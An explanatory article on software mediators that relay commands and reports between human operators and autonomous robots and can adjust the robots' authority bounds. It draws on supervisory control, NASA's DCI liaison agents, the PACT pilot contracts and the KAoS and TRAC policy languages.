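# Software mediators between human operators and autonomous robots

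## Sharing control between a person and a robot

A software mediator is a program that passes a human operator's commands to an autonomous robot and the robot's reports back to the operator. It can also change what the robot may do without asking the operator first. The operator remains responsible for what the robot does, whether they drive it with a joystick, watch it work or only answer its requests. The robot's authority bounds are the limits within which it may start actions on its own. A designer can set these bounds for a task, a place or one part of a system. For example, a robot may be allowed to drive anywhere in a building but not to open any doors.

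The idea of sharing control grew out of remote control. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built pairs of linked mechanical arms for handling radioactive material (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016). The operator moved one arm on the safe side of a shielding wall, and the other arm copied the movement on the far side. Engineers call this kind of direct control from a distance teleoperation. At the opposite extreme, a fully autonomous robot receives a goal and no further help. Most practical systems fall between the two, for reasons that have changed little since the 1960s.

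### What goes wrong at the extremes

Delay is the oldest objection to controlling a robot by hand. In 1993 the German experiment ROTEX flew a robot on the Space Shuttle that people on the ground could control, with a round-trip signal delay of six to seven seconds. An operator who waits to see the result of each correction spends at least that long on every one, so twenty corrections take at least two minutes. The ROTEX operators also could not feel what the robot touched. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*. A force that reaches the operator's hand late disturbs the movement it should guide and makes the control unstable. The delay for the Mars rovers is several minutes, and nobody tries to steer them by joystick.

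A distant operator also sees less than the robot senses. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of ground robots on rough terrain, describes operators who judge the ground from incomplete, delayed camera images while the robot uses its onboard sensors. Their assessments of whether a slope is passable can differ, and either can be wrong.

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots that work in disaster areas or dispose of bombs are still mainly teleoperated and need continuous input from at least one skilled operator. Adding robots therefore means adding operators or leaving some robots idle. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues built a system that lets the robots do more alone, and tested it for 40 minutes in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. One operator worked with a team of five robots, one of which had already been disabled by water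 damage. By their measure, the team reached an autonomy ratio of 86%, which compares the time robots spent working or planning alone with the time the operator spent driving or repairing them. Yet the operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission, with 31.4% of the mission spent driving robots by hand, 27.3% monitoring them and about 19.5% troubleshooting.

Some of the operator's workload was due to bad luck. The lost robot was the one that detected rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand, and one robot with a software and network fault accounted for more than half of the driving. There was also only one mission and no comparison run, so it is unknown how much effort the autonomy saved. Still, four mostly autonomous robots took up most of one person's time.

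Leaving the robot alone fails on events that its designers did not foresee, or foresaw only one at a time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars met dark traffic signals, which they treat as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a burst of requests created a backlog, and some late replies added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure". Stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one car, but when a whole fleet asks at once, it is limited by the number of people available to answer.

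Sheridan argued that many tasks in space are too unpredictable to automate or too rare to justify a special machine, while sending a person is dangerous and expensive. He thought it self-defeating to frame the problem as humans versus robots, and proposed dividing the work between them.

### Supervisory control and its two computers

Ferrell and Sheridan introduced that division in 1967 under the name supervisory control. They modelled it on how a manager works with a member of staff, giving general directions and getting summaries back. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as an arrangement in which a person interprets the situation with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer tries to reach automatically.

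Supervisory control uses two feedback loops. If the subgoal is to grip a bolt, a computer beside the robot reads the force sensors and keeps adjusting the grip, while the operator learns only whether the grip succeeded. A six-second delay still slows new orders, but it no longer disrupts the grip. The ROTEX team used this approach. Operators rehearsed a task on a simulation that had no delay, then sent the finished task up for the robot to carry out with its own sensors. Supervisory control helps even without a delay, because a local computer can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

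Sheridan's 1984 report also splits the computer in two. A human-interactive computer works with the operator, in terms suited to people. One or more task-interactive computers run the machinery. Between them there is usually a gap, which may be a slow or narrow communication link or simply the fact that one station has to serve many machines in turn. The human-interactive computer helps the operator with six jobs:

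1. planning the work;
2. teaching the plan to the task computers, that is, giving them commands;
3. monitoring what they do;
4. discovering when they have failed or finished;
5. intervening, whether to handle an emergency, to take manual control or to reprogram;
6. learning from experience.

Sheridan then divided the human-interactive computer into a part that issues commands and coordinates the task computers, and a part that answers the operator's questions and gives advice. He compared them to an organisation's command staff and research staff.

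The mediator descends from this computer, by way of the liaison agents that NASA later put between people and automated control software. The computer already translates, coordinates and reports, but Sheridan did not give it its own authority over the robot's permissions. The human plans, commands and intervenes, and the computer assists. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, places the split fifth in a series of six stages that begins with hands-on work. In the sixth, one person supervises many machines, each with its own task computer, as the operator in the Swiss quarry does.

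Supervising is a different job from driving, and people are not obviously good at it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reviewed the research for the US Army's air defence and found two recurring problems. Operators lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), and their skills decay without practice. Their main case is the Patriot missile system, which crews in both Gulf wars ran against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that they only monitored. It engaged the missiles successfully, but despite human monitoring throughout, it also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times because it had misclassified what it was tracking.

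### The scale of control

A person and a robot can divide the work in several ways that fall between teleoperation and full autonomy. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues described five of them in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997). They tied each to a place in their robot's three-layer software. The bottom layer contained skills such as grasping or avoiding obstacles. The middle, sequencing layer switched skills on and off to carry out a task, and a planner at the top turned goals into tasks.

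| Step | Who does what | Where the human's input enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | The human controls every movement; the robot has no autonomy | The motors, bypassing all three layers |
| Guided | The human leads throughout, but the robot can avoid obstacles or grasp by itself | Skills |
| Traded | The robot does most tasks alone; the human takes complete control for a hard part or a rescue, then gives it back | Sequencing and skills |
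| Supervisory | The robot works nearly alone; the human watches constantly and can stop or correct it | Sequencing |
| Teaming | Human and robot each have full autonomy and communicate about a joint task | Planning, in the form of goals |

The 1997 paper numbers the steps the other way, from 1 for teaming to 5 for teleoperation. The supervisory step is narrower than Sheridan's supervisory control, which also lets the operator take over manually. On this scale, a manual takeover counts as traded control.

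Kortenkamp and colleagues focused on traded control, in which human and robot take turns during one task. In space, this lets astronauts spend their time on the steps that need them while the robot does the tedious ones. However, handing control back to the robot is risky because it lacks information about what the human changed while in control.

Their simulated space-station robot had a semi-autonomous setting in which the software asked, before each basic action, whether the human or the robot should perform it. In one example, the human took over grasping a lamp and then told the robot to do the rest without further questions. From such trials they concluded that the robot's level of autonomy must be adjustable during a task. They also wanted users to be able to approve actions in groups, since answering a query at every step would soon become tiresome.

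Other authors divide the range differently. Feng and colleagues use four modes (direct, safeguarded, shared control and supervised autonomy), which they treat as points on a continuum. Oberacker and colleagues use three. Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, is based on who makes the decision. At the first level the computer offers no help, at the fifth it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at the tenth it ignores the operator.

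However, a single step on any of these scales is a coarse description. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) point out in *Coactive Design* that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency (what a robot can do without help) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). A robot may be capable of an action that nobody wants it to take on its own. Both properties vary from task to task, so a single number for the whole robot leaves out most of what an operator needs to know. Authority bounds concern self-directedness and can be as fine-grained as the work requires.

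### Who may change the level

Three terms describe systems whose level of autonomy can change during work.

- **Adjustable autonomy** is the ability of a robot to work at different levels of autonomy at different times, whoever makes the change.
- **Adaptive automation** is an arrangement in which the software decides, while the system is running, which functions to automate and how far.
- **Mixed initiative** is an arrangement in which human and robot can each take control of some part of the work from the other.

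Authors define the terms for changing a robot's autonomy differently. Johnson and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" for changes that either side starts. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) reserves it for systems in which only humans make the change. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) distinguishes "adaptive" systems, in which the automation decides, from "adaptable" ones and from mixed-initiative systems, which combine the two. It is safer to state who can change the authority bounds: only the operator under operator-initiated switching, or either the operator or the software under mixed-initiative switching.

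"Mixed initiative" was first used in 1970 to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) defines the term strictly for robots, requiring that the human and the robot each have the authority to seize the initiative from the other. Jiang and Arkin found that many systems called mixed-initiative let only the human take over. The 1997 prototype would not meet their definition either, despite the title of its paper, because the human started every change of level.

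There is some evidence that operators want both the person and the robot to be able to initiate a shift in control. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a user study of remote supervision with people of varying experience, concludes that operators need to be able to step in and robots to request help. This conclusion is based on operators' perceptions and preferences, and requesting help falls short of taking control.

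### An inspection robot

In an invented example, a wheeled robot with one arm makes rounds in a chemical plant. It reads gauges on its own but must ask before touching a valve, although its arm is strong and precise enough to turn one. The operator, who looks after several such robots from a control room, can call it away in the middle of a round, perhaps to look at a suspected leak.

This robot's place on the scale depends on what it is doing. While it reads gauges, it is close to the supervisory step. At a valve, it behaves like the fifth of Sheridan's ten levels, proposing an action and waiting for approval. If the operator drives it to the leak manually and then sends it back to its gauges, the operator and robot are trading control.

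The plant could run the robot without a mediator, but the operator would then have to remember what each robot is allowed to do, change the settings by hand when conditions change, and note which gauge was next before driving the robot to the leak. An operator could manage this with one robot on a quiet day, but might not with six robots during an alarm.

A mediator would take over this bookkeeping and some of the decisions. It would store the rule about valves and forward each request with the reading that prompted it. When the operator called the robot away, the mediator would pause the round, record the robot's progress, and check what had changed before resuming. If a maintenance crew entered the pump hall, the mediator could withdraw the robot's permission to drive there without waiting for the operator to think of it. The operator would then have to keep track of both the mediator and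 the robot, since a robot that stops at the pump hall door may have a fault or may be following a limit the mediator has just set.

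## What makes an interface agent a mediator

Most of the software between an operator and a robot is not a mediator. At the chemical plant, for example, one program shows the operator the inspection robot's camera feed, another stops the robot's arm before it hits a pipe, and a third plans the robot's route between gauges. An interface agent (a program that handles a person's dealings with other software) must pass three tests to count as a mediator.

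An agent passes the separation test if it sits outside the robot's own controller, the software that turns tasks into movement. If the robot could still finish a task after the agent was switched off halfway through, the agent is separate. The agent passes the traffic test if it carries both commands to the robot and reports back to the operator. It passes the authority test if it can change the robot's authority bounds, the limits on what the robot may do without asking.

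| Program | What it does at the plant | Why it is not a mediator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Shows the robot's position, camera picture and gauge readings | It leaves the robot's permissions alone |
| Safety filter | Shortens an arm movement that would hit a pipe | It alters one command at a time |
| Adviser | Recommends which robot to send to a leak | Nothing changes until the operator acts |
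| Planner | Puts the gauges in an efficient order | It belongs to the robot's controller |

A safety filter can overrule an operator without being a mediator. *An alternative control structure for telerobotics* describes a controller that carries out an operator's commands despite communication delays, avoids obstacles, and modifies commands that could create a hazard or damage equipment. Each correction applies to one command and leaves the robot's permissions unchanged, so the controller fails the authority test. A filter would pass if it responded to repeated near misses in one part of the plant by barring the arm from that area until further notice.

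An adviser becomes a mediator when the operator lets it act on its own recommendations. For example, a program that recommends closing a pump hall to robots is an adviser, but it becomes a mediator if the operator lets it close the hall itself. A planner differs from both because it chooses what the robot does next within limits that a mediator can change.

### One liaison agent per person

In the early 2000s, a group at NASA's Johnson Space Center built the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) system. The group included Bonasso and Kortenkamp, who had worked on traded control in the 1990s. DCI gave each person their own software agent to deal with automated control software on their behalf.

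The machine in this case was a water-recovery plant, not a robot. It turned waste water from washing, urine and breath into drinking water. Its control software managed more than 200 sensors and actuators and ran unattended in a test from January 2001 to April 2002. The software used 3T, which has the same three layers as the robot's architecture in the traded-control work. Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004) note in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* that 3T had controlled both robots and life-support systems.

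Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, in *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, call such control programs "immobots", or immobile robots, because the programs compute much as robots do. The team also planned to connect DCI to mobile inspection robots. But a water plant stays in place, and a closed valve usually stays closed for at least an hour. DCI is therefore good evidence that engineers can build this kind of mediator, but weaker evidence of how well one would work with a robot, whose surroundings change while the operator is looking elsewhere.

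Three engineers looked after the plant while doing other jobs. The Prime had first responsibility for faults, a Backup took over if the Prime could not respond, and a Coordinator oversaw both. Each engineer had an Ariel agent, named after the spirit in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. The design gave each agent nine services, but the 2003 prototype had five.

| Service | What it does | In the 2003 prototype? |
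| --- | --- | --- |
| State management | Keeps a model of the person's activity, role, location and schedule | Yes |
| User interface | Reaches the person by screen, pager or email | Yes |
| Notification | Decides which events the person needs to know about, and how urgently | Yes |
| Task status | Tracks whether the person has accepted, started and finished a task | Yes |
| Location | Works out where the person is and whether they are online | Yes |
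| Command and authorization | Obtains permission to act on the plant and gets the automation ready | No |
| Interruption handling | Limits the disruption when urgent work breaks into a person's other tasks | No |
| Interactive procedure | Lets the person temporarily change a procedure that the control software runs | No, but a standalone version existed |
| Interactive event | Lets the person define a new event to watch for | No |

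Other programs, which the team called augmenting software, dealt with the machines. An Event Detection Assistant searched the data from the control software for patterns and turned them into events a person could understand. A Conversion Assistant for Planning translated between people's schedules and the plans of an automated planner that assigned their work.

Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in *Helping Humans*, demonstrated the prototype with a fault that stopped communication in the control software and required a manual restart. The planner assigned the repair to the Prime, who was offline, so his Ariel agent paged him. When he did not answer, the agent repeated the request more urgently, then reported to the planner that the task had failed. The planner then gave the repair to the Backup. Her agent found her online and alerted her on screen. She accepted the task, travelled to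 the lab, read a summary of the fault that her agent had saved, and made the repair. Her agent notified her when the plant was back to normal.

This exchange changed only the engineers' schedules. In the 2003 prototype, an Ariel agent was a liaison but not yet a mediator. The prototype passed the separation test because the plant could run without it. It half passed the traffic test because it carried reports to people but had no working service for sending their commands to the plant. It failed the authority test because the missing services were the ones that could have changed what the control software did.

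It was still more than a personal assistant. The DCI team compared it with Electric Elves, a project whose agents rescheduled meetings and tracked where people were. Those agents helped people deal with one another, whereas NASA needed agents that helped people deal with a separate class of autonomous software.

### Manual, mediated and automated actions

The command and authorization service existed by 2004. To explain it, Martin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action on the plant. In a manual action, a person works directly on the hardware, for example by turning a valve. In a mediated action, a person or another outside source instructs the control software, which carries out the action. In an automated action, the control software acts during normal operation without an outside request.

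The same physical action can be automated or mediated. In the plant's reverse-osmosis unit, reversing the water flow sends a small ball along each tube to scrape off deposits. This cleaning is automated when the control software runs it on schedule, and mediated when an engineer sees that the water quality has dropped and orders an extra cleaning. Replacing the unit's worn membranes is manual.

"Mediated" here means only that the action goes through the control software. An engineer who typed the cleaning command straight into that software would also be performing a mediated action, with no mediator involved. Conversely, a mediator can be most useful for manual work, when it has to stop the automation from interfering. A request through DCI went as follows:

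1. The engineer told their Ariel agent which activity they wanted to perform.
2. The agent passed the request to a central Command and Authorization Manager that served all the Ariel agents.
3. The manager queried a program called the Augmentation for Commanding, which shared the control software's models of the plant and its procedures. This program returned the parts of the plant that the activity would affect, and any conflicts with the current settings of eight valves and ten pumps.
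4. The manager granted the request unless someone else held permission for an overlapping part of the plant. If it refused, it sent the engineer a list of the conflicts.
5. If the engineer went ahead, the control software prepared the plant, for example by shutting down one unit. Most hand-operated devices had no sensors, so when the preparation included a manual step, the software asked the engineer to do it and confirm.
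6. The Ariel agent reported that the plant was ready. The engineer did the work and then gave up the permission.

DCI passes the authority test at the fifth step, where it temporarily reduced what the control software could do on its own. The software could normally shut down the biological unit if the pressure in the unit's tubes left the usual range. An engineer clearing bacterial film from those tubes by hand would deliberately upset the pressure, so DCI had the software suspend automatic shutdowns during the job.

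The mediator in this case was a chain of programs, because an Ariel agent could not change the control software's behaviour by itself and the Augmentation for Commanding had no direct contact with people. The tests therefore apply to the whole chain between the person and the controller.

The 2004 version supported only four maintenance activities. The control software carried out one of these itself, the extra membrane cleaning. For the other three, DCI prepared the plant and the engineer did the work. The team was still working out which settings to restore after a job when another job might need them.

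### Why interaction stayed out of the controller

The DCI team put all this in separate programs mainly so that the control software could respond on time. Control software often has to react within a fixed period, and it may have little computing power to spare. If it also had to find out whether an engineer was at a desk and compose a pager message, it might close a valve late. Martin and colleagues moved even the search for noteworthy events out of the control software and gave it separate computing resources.

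Another reason was that engineers build the automation first. Martin and colleagues observe that designers have to show that it works before anyone will pay attention to how people interact with it. Engineers can add a separate layer later without rewriting the controller, and they can change it more often. After installing DCI in a NASA water laboratory, the team at first restarted it three or four times a week to upgrade it, which would be hard to tolerate in a program that also ran the pumps.

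Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in *Aiding Collaboration Among Humans and Complex Software Agents*, concluded from experience that the simpler solution of wrapping the controller in a thin layer of translation code and giving the operator a good screen is not enough. A mediator has to keep working while the operator is away from the screen, and it needs knowledge of both the operator's situation and the machine's.

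The separation has limits. The controller must be able to suspend or modify its own behaviour when the mediator requests it, and no outside program can add that ability to a controller that lacks it. The mediator also needs an accurate model of what the controller does. For three of the four maintenance activities, the team had to write new models of how to prepare the plant, because the control software had never needed to run those activities on their own. Adding a mediator to an existing robot will therefore probably require changes to the robot's software.

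A separate mediator also adds points where communication can fail. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe an example in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*, from 28 January 2004, the day DCI began operating in the laboratory. At 5:30 in the morning the control software lost communication, and DCI paged the Prime. His pager battery was dead, so he learned of the fault only when he arrived at nine. Colleagues who arrived earlier did not phone him, because they assumed he had received the page. The team bought pagers for all the engineers and reminded everyone to keep using the telephone.

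DCI did better in a later drill, deliberately held while both the Prime and the Backup were in meetings. The engineers resolved the simulated fault in about an hour. The team had only anecdotal evidence that this was faster than their old routine, in which the Prime tried to check the displays every four hours when out of the office and coordinated repairs by phone. The laboratory services that Schreckenghost and colleagues describe were notification, planning and location tracking, so this experience concerns DCI as a liaison and is not evidence of how engineers got on with software that changed the controller's permissions.

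### An agent in the fast layers

Levy and Granot (2003), in *Agent-based human robot interaction in a supervised autonomous system*, wanted the operator to be able to step in at every level of a layered robot controller, from general plans down to rapid motor control. They gave the agent two roles, depending on the level.

At the fast layers, the agent smooths the change from what the robot is doing to what the operator wants. Suppose a driver grabs the joystick while a vehicle is turning under its own control. The vehicle could lurch if the steering jumped straight to the joystick's position, so the agent would move the steering there gradually. At the slower layers, where there is time to examine a command, the agent acts as an intelligent interface that can stop a less experienced operator from intervening catastrophically. Levy and Granot insisted that the operator should be able to switch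 this restraint off completely.

This need not contradict NASA's decision to keep interaction out of the time-critical controller, because the two teams had different kinds of intervention in mind. The water engineers requested permission for a maintenance job and could wait while software prepared the plant. Someone taking over a moving vehicle cannot wait, and an agent too slow to follow the vehicle's movement cannot smooth the handover. A mediator for a robot that people also drive by hand probably needs a small component in the fast layers, with the rest kept outside them as NASA recommended.

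Neither role clearly passes the authority test on its own. Smoothing affects how control transfers to the operator, and restraint at the slower layers limits the person, not the robot. Granot's later work comes closer. *Agent based Human Robot Interaction of a combat bulldozer* (Granot and Feldman, 2004) describes a small bulldozer, built from a Lego Mindstorms kit, that works on its own under a person's supervision. Its agents negotiate between the operator's requests and the software that controls each task. The paper proposes that when an operator steps in because the robot is behaving badly, the agent should disconnect or adapt whatever is causing the trouble. An agent that disconnects one of the robot's own behaviours changes what the robot may do.

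Granot and Feldman chose a bulldozer partly because its work does not need great accuracy, and they designed the model so that they could also study a small group of such machines. A Lego bulldozer can show that the handover logic runs, but it is poor evidence of whether a full-sized machine would stay steady when a driver takes over at speed.

### Speaking for a group of robots

Agents that stand between one operator and many robots usually pass the traffic test easily but have difficulty with the authority test. Around 2010, the US Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated a team of robots for one person. When something blocked the robots' way, RoboLeader proposed new routes, which the operator could accept or change, so it was an adviser. With standing permission to reroute the team, it would have been a planner. To be a mediator, it would also have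 needed the authority to decide, for example, which robots could change their own routes.

Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020), in *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, studied an agent that talked much more. Participants had to evacuate five households from a simulated town before a wildfire arrived, using ten drones and a rescue vehicle. They gave spoken orders to an animated on-screen character, the spokesperson, which passed them to the drones. A typical order named a "play", such as searching an area or guiding a resident to safety, and the drones organised themselves to carry it out. The spokesperson reported what the drones found, offered advice, asked for approval to act, and could talk to residents itself.

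Two people in another room played the spokesperson, which was not yet real software. One chose its words and the other entered the orders into the simulation. Of the 31 participants, 29 completed two rounds. They saved an average of 2.1 households in the first and 3.0 in the second, which suggests that they were learning the task. The experimenters noted that participants who asked the spokesperson for advice generally did better. One participant who chatted with it at length but never followed its advice saved nobody. Since everyone had a spokesperson, the study could not measure how much it contributed, and people who ask for advice may be better at the task anyway.

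As built, the spokesperson was a liaison and an adviser. The operator decided what the drones should do, and the spokesperson asked before acting. In a simulated pilot experiment, Chaffey and colleagues also trained software to choose what should happen when a drone found residents. The drone could warn them, the spokesperson could try to persuade them, or the operator could step in. The choice took account of how close the fire was and how busy the operator was. A spokesperson with this ability would in effect decide which cases the robots could handle without the operator, so it would pass the authority test.

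### Extended reality as a mediation layer

Extended reality (XR) covers headsets and similar devices that add computer graphics to a person's view of the world or replace that view. In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) argue that XR can pass information both ways between a person and a robot. The headset shows the robot's plans in the place where they will happen, and the person sends back instructions, limits, approvals or interruptions through speech, gaze and gestures.

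One example is a robot that lifts a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. The planned movement may avoid every collision and still be unacceptable because the arm passes close to the patient's face or blocks the nurse's access to the wound. A preview laid over the real bed lets the nurse see this in advance and approve, restrict, delay or stop the movement.

Grubert and colleagues say that such a layer mediates between what people want and how the robot interprets it, between the robot's plans and human judgment, between different degrees of shared control, and between the roles of several people around one robot. For these roles, they want the headset to show who is in charge of the robot, for which task, and which approvals are pending. They also want each approval to specify what it covers, such as one path, a level of autonomy or a limited time.

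Whether this amounts to mediation depends on what the software does with an approval. If the headset only previews a path and passes on the nurse's consent, it is a two-way display, and the nurse changes what the robot may do. Grubert and colleagues also suggest that a movement might need fresh approval after the surroundings change. Software that cancels an approval because the patient has moved passes the authority test, since it withdraws permission without waiting for the nurse to notice. It would also pass on a tablet. Grubert and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary screens can perform some of these functions, and that XR has an advantage mainly when the position of things in the room matters.

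The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment. It suggests experiments, such as showing people plans that are technically feasible but wrong for the situation and counting how many they catch.

### Robots that run on two models

Some current robots use one AI model to talk to people and plan, and another to move the body. Google DeepMind announced a pair of this kind in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the reasoning model, which interprets video, directs other software tools and coordinates several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the wider family, including a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movement. A newer VLA followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable.

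According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, ER 2 plans multi-step tasks, converses with people and leaves movement to a lower-level VLA. Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots* explains that developers register the VLA, or a navigation program, as a tool that ER 2 can call while the robot is working. The robot keeps moving while ER 2 works out the next step. If a person enters the work area, the robot stops, waits until the area is clear and then resumes.

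ER 2 passes the traffic test, and it does the talking itself, which hidden people had to do for Chaffey and colleagues. The separation test is harder to apply because the result depends on the task. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that was given a single instruction to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The VLA controlled the picking up, walking and placing. If ER 2 failed halfway through that task, the VLA could presumably finish it. If ER 2 failed during a job with dozens of steps, the VLA would soon run out of instructions, because ER 2 would be the robot's planner.

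This boundary is moving. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports on an earlier VLA that could write out short steps in words before acting. If asked to sort clothes, it might first write an instruction to move the gripper closer to them. It made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with this ability switched on. As a VLA does more of its own planning, the model above it increasingly resembles a separate agent.

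ER 2 does not clearly pass the authority test. It decides when to call the VLA and when to stop it, but those are decisions about actions. Developers set the limits through the list of tools they give it. If they connect the navigation program but not the gripper, the robot may drive but not grasp, and ER 2 can choose only from those tools. If a fixed rule forbids the robot from moving while someone is nearby, stopping for a person does not change the limits either. The case is less clear when ER 2 refuses a dangerous action and asks a human for help, an ability that Google DeepMind's published ASIMOV-Agentic test measures. A model that decides when to ask partly sets its own authority bounds, but there is then no third party between the operator and the robot.

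For most tasks, ER 2 both plans the robot's actions and communicates with the operator on the robot's behalf. So if ER 2 mistakes one valve for another, it will plan for the wrong valve and may also tell the operator that the correct one is closed.

Timing is another reason not to rely on the reasoning model for everything. According to Google DeepMind figures reported by Innovation Post, ER 2 correctly recognised when to stop or complete an action 91.3% of the time, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for tidying a room, but an arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre in that time. Emergency stops belong in a faster layer, for the same reason that NASA kept pager messages out of the software that ran the valves.

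A designer could turn a two-model robot into a mediated one by adding a program between the operator and ER 2. This program would keep the list of tools, add or remove tools as conditions changed, and check ER 2's reports against the robot's sensors. It could be a language model, as long as ER 2 could not edit the list.

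## How the limits on a robot's initiative are written

A list of permitted tools is a simple way to write down authority bounds, but it can only allow or forbid each tool. The operator cannot use it to write "ask me first", "only while the hall is empty" or "not while a crew is working on that unit". Designers have tried four forms that can express some of these conditions: one level of autonomy for the whole robot, a contract for each task, policies about kinds of action, and locks on parts of the system.

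### One level for the whole robot

The coarsest form is a single step on a scale of autonomy, applied to every action. Suppose the inspection robot has to read 40 gauges and close one valve on its round. No single step suits both tasks. If the robot must wait for approval before every action, the operator has to answer 41 requests, 40 of them just to read a gauge. If the robot may go ahead unless the operator objects, an operator who is busy with another robot for a minute may look back to find the valve already closed.

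A single level is still useful because an operator can read it at a glance, remember it for each of six robots, and lower it with one command when something goes wrong. It probably works well enough for a robot whose actions all carry about the same risk.

### A contract for each task

British military researchers attached the level to the task instead of the machine. The Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project for the UK Ministry of Defence, developed software to help fast-jet pilots who have too much to do at once. It divided the work using a scheme called PACT, for "pilot authorisation and control of tasks". *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a 2002 symposium on disorientation in military vehicles, describes PACT as a set of contracts between pilot and computer. Each contract gives one task, or a group of related tasks, one of six levels.

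| Level | Computer's autonomy | Pilot's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, Automatic | Full | Can interrupt |
| 4, Direct support | Advises, then acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke the action |
| 3, In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice |
| 1, At call | Advises only on request | Full |
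| 0, Commanded | None | Full |

The middle levels are named after terms armies use for units that support one another, which military users already know. The biggest change for a busy pilot is between level 3, where nothing happens if the pilot ignores a proposal, and level 4, where the computer goes ahead with it.

A program called the Tasking Interface Manager tracks the contracts and which tasks are pending, active and complete. It combines the mission plan with data from other modules about the aircraft and the pilot. Pilots can set levels as personal defaults, during preflight planning, or in the air by voice, touch screen or the buttons on the throttle and stick. They can also agree in advance to rules that change a level automatically. Because of these rules, the Tasking Interface Manager passes the authority test for a mediator.

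Taylor and colleagues' example of a contract covers the release of chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses enemy radar. At level 5, the default, the computer releases chaff by itself and the pilot can only interrupt. When less than 30% of the chaff is left, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0. At level 4, the computer announces a release and carries it out unless the pilot revokes it. At level 2, it can only recommend a release, and at level 0 the pilot manages the chaff alone.

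The contract does not allow a drop to level 3 or 1. The computer can therefore never wait for the pilot to authorise a release, or withhold advice until the pilot asks for it, however little chaff remains. The 30% threshold permits a drop but does not determine its size, so the contract also needs conditions for choosing among the three levels. The software stores the circumstances that trigger each change, and the pilot can look them up.

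Contracts also let one event affect several tasks differently. For a pilot who knows they are disoriented and is trying to recover, Taylor and colleagues propose raising flight-control recovery from level 2 to level 3, ground-collision avoidance from 3 to 4, and mission replanning from 1 to 2. A single level for the whole aircraft could not set these tasks separately. The proposed changes come from an analysis on paper, although the project did demonstrate the software in a scenario with a sudden threat.

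A contract covers only the tasks listed, and it sets how much say the pilot has, not how the computer does the job. For example, Level 5 for chaff does not limit how much the computer may release at once. Contracts that are reasonable individually can also clash when two tasks need the same resource.

### Policies that permit, forbid or oblige

A policy applies to a kind of action, no matter which task leads to it. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed KAoS, a policy system they have used for teams of people and robots. A KAoS policy is an enforceable constraint on what a particular actor does in a particular situation. Authorization policies permit or forbid an action, while obligation policies require one or waive the requirement.

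At the chemical plant, one authorization policy could permit the robot to drive in the pump hall and another could forbid it to turn valves. An obligation policy could require it to report its position every ten minutes, with a waiver while it is in a lift with no signal. The reporting duty is hard to express as a level or a contract because it continues whatever the robot is working on.

Writing the same duty as a policy, instead of in the robot's code, lets the operator change it without reprogramming the robot and apply it to every robot at the plant. KAoS uses a web standard for defining categories and the relations between them, so a policy about vehicles can cover every type of vehicle in the plant's vocabulary.

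Many of the limits that operators want require a robot to ask before it acts. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) presents a language for such limits called TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), which Myers and Morley developed at the research institute SRI International. Agents under TRAC may do anything that the operator's guidance does not restrict. A permission requirement makes an agent seek approval before certain actions, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement reserves certain decisions, such as where to put a staging base, for the operator.

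A permission requirement has two parts. The context describes when the requirement applies, and can refer to what the agent believes, what goal it is pursuing and what it is doing at the moment. The activity describes the actions that need approval, using labels that programmers have attached to the agent's plans. For example, Myers and Morley translate "seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager" as follows:

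- **Context:** the agent's goal is to carry out a survey that the operations manager requested.
- **Activity:** any plan with the label "abandon", if the current task is a survey.

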